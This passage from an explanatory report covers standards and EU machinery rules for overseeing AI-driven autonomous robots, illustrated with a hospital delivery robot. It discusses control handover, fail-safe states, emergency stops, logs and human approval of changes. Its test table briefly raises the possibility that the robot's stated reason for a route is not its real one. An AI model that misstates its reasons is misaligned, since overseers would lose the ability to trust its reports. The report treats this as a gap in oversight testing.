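| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Ways to observe an AI system's state, transfer control to a person and back, and test the transfer | 2024; a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Advice on organising human oversight of AI | Still a draft in 2025; gives guidance, not requirements |
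| IEEE 7009 | Methods for designing fail-safe mechanisms and measuring how well they work | 2024; voluntary |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for an autonomous product | Third edition, 2023; voluntary |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring on the road | Draft completed in January 2026, with a vote planned for June; binding only where countries apply it |

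ISO/IEC TS 8200 is useful because it treats a transfer of control as a process that takes time and can fail. A supervisor who takes over a robot halfway through a round needs to know what it is carrying, where it was going and what it had already signalled to other machines that it would do. IEEE 7009 addresses the case in which nobody takes over and the robot must reach a safe state on its own.

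A safety case, as UL 4600 uses the term, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or a pass mark. For the hospital robot, one claim might be that it never blocks a fire exit for more than ten seconds. The manufacturer would explain why the claim holds, supply test results and keep checking the claim while the robot is in use. This approach suits a replanning machine fairly well, because old test results may not apply to a new model version and the manufacturer has to update the argument. However, a persuasive argument can still rest on a false assumption, so it is important that the reviewer is independent.

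The new UN regulation takes a similar approach to road vehicles. It is meant for automated driving in general, while the earlier Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping. Neither applies to hospital robots. Vehicle manufacturers should confirm the adopted text and the date it takes effect with the authority that approves their vehicles.

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. If a hospital makes IEEE 7009 a condition of purchase, the manufacturer has to follow it. The contract should name the edition, since standards bodies revise their standards every few years.

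### Testing the hospital robot

An assessor could learn a lot about the robot by trying it for an afternoon. Each test below draws on the Machinery Regulation, including its rules for self-evolving machines.

| Test | The robot passes if | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order a delivery to a room outside its area | Separate software blocks the trip, whatever the model plans | Whether every place inside the area is suitable at every hour |
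| Press the emergency stop, then release it | It stays still until someone restarts it | Whether it then resumes the old plan or writes a new one |
| Disconnect the supervisor's station | It reaches a safe state and does not carry on working | Whether anyone had been watching the station |
| Close the service corridor | It shows the new route and a reason that staff understand | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
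| Ask which software is installed | It immediately lists the software it needs to operate safely | The planner's version, if the manufacturer does not class it as necessary for safety |
| Ask for last month's records | They show what the safety software decided | Why the model chose its routes |

Most of the gaps in the last column arise because the regulation treats a machine's instructions largely as part of a product that the manufacturer finishes before sale. That was true of a conveyor or a welding arm and is still true of the hospital robot's brakes, but the robot's plan does not exist until a nurse asks for something, and it may change before the robot arrives.

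The rule on starting has the same origin. A person must deliberately operate a control to start a machine, restart it after a stop, or make a "significant change in the operating conditions", which could include many field revisions. But a machine in automatic mode may do all three by itself if this causes no hazardous situation, and a delivery robot is nearly always in automatic mode.

The duty to assess risks before sale also becomes harder to meet. An engineer can list what may go wrong when an arm repeats one movement, but no one can list every round that a model might plan in a building where wards move and corridors close. The manufacturer can still assess limits that apply to every round, such as top speed, maximum load and the places the robot may never enter. Its assessment is most convincing when separate software enforces those limits.

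### Flexible or prescriptive rules?

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), a January statement by European machine builders and other industry groups, asks the Commission to postpone some security requirements, including the five-year log. It argues that the requirements are unclear, that the relevant standards will arrive only in late 2026, and that a separate cybersecurity law will make companies do the same work twice. It adds that the burden is heaviest for small firms. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes a request to delay the AI provisions too.

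More broadly, flexible rules let a regulator specify a result without knowing which technology will achieve it. A key switch for choosing the operating mode makes more sense on a robot arm behind a fence than on a robot that takes spoken requests on six floors. Detailed rules also go out of date. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in April, participants in the expert group suggested leaving standards for particular types of machine out of the official guide, partly because keeping such detail current would take too much work. The aircraft standard ASTM F3269 is an example of a flexible rule.

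Supporters of prescriptive rules can reply that most manufacturers assess their own machines. If a rule requires "appropriate" oversight, the company that profits from a cheap design also decides what is appropriate, and the hospital learns whether the company was right only after an accident. If the rule instead requires that a stopped robot stay stopped, a nurse can check this in a minute. Precise rules may also help small firms, which cannot afford long legal arguments about what a vague rule means. Manufacturers who complain that the new requirements are unclear are partly asking for more detail.

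But a precise rule can fail even when everyone obeys it, as the vineyard's 20-metre limit did. Precise rules work best for things that do not depend on how the model plans: how a stop works, how long records are kept, who may widen the robot's task, and which changes need a person's approval. A general goal backed by tests works better for the choice of route. The Machinery Regulation is already precise about stops and record retention. It is much vaguer about who may widen the task and which changes need approval, which matter most for a machine that revises its own plan.

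The guide may fill part of the gap, though it will not be legally binding. By 11 November, according to IBF Solutions, the Commission had released four provisional chapters, on security and control systems, seat restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished, ten weeks before the law applies. A hospital that buys its robot in March would be wise to write the missing rules into the contract: notice before every update, records of the planner's revisions, kept for ten years, and a person's approval before the robot takes medicines anywhere except the ward that ordered them.
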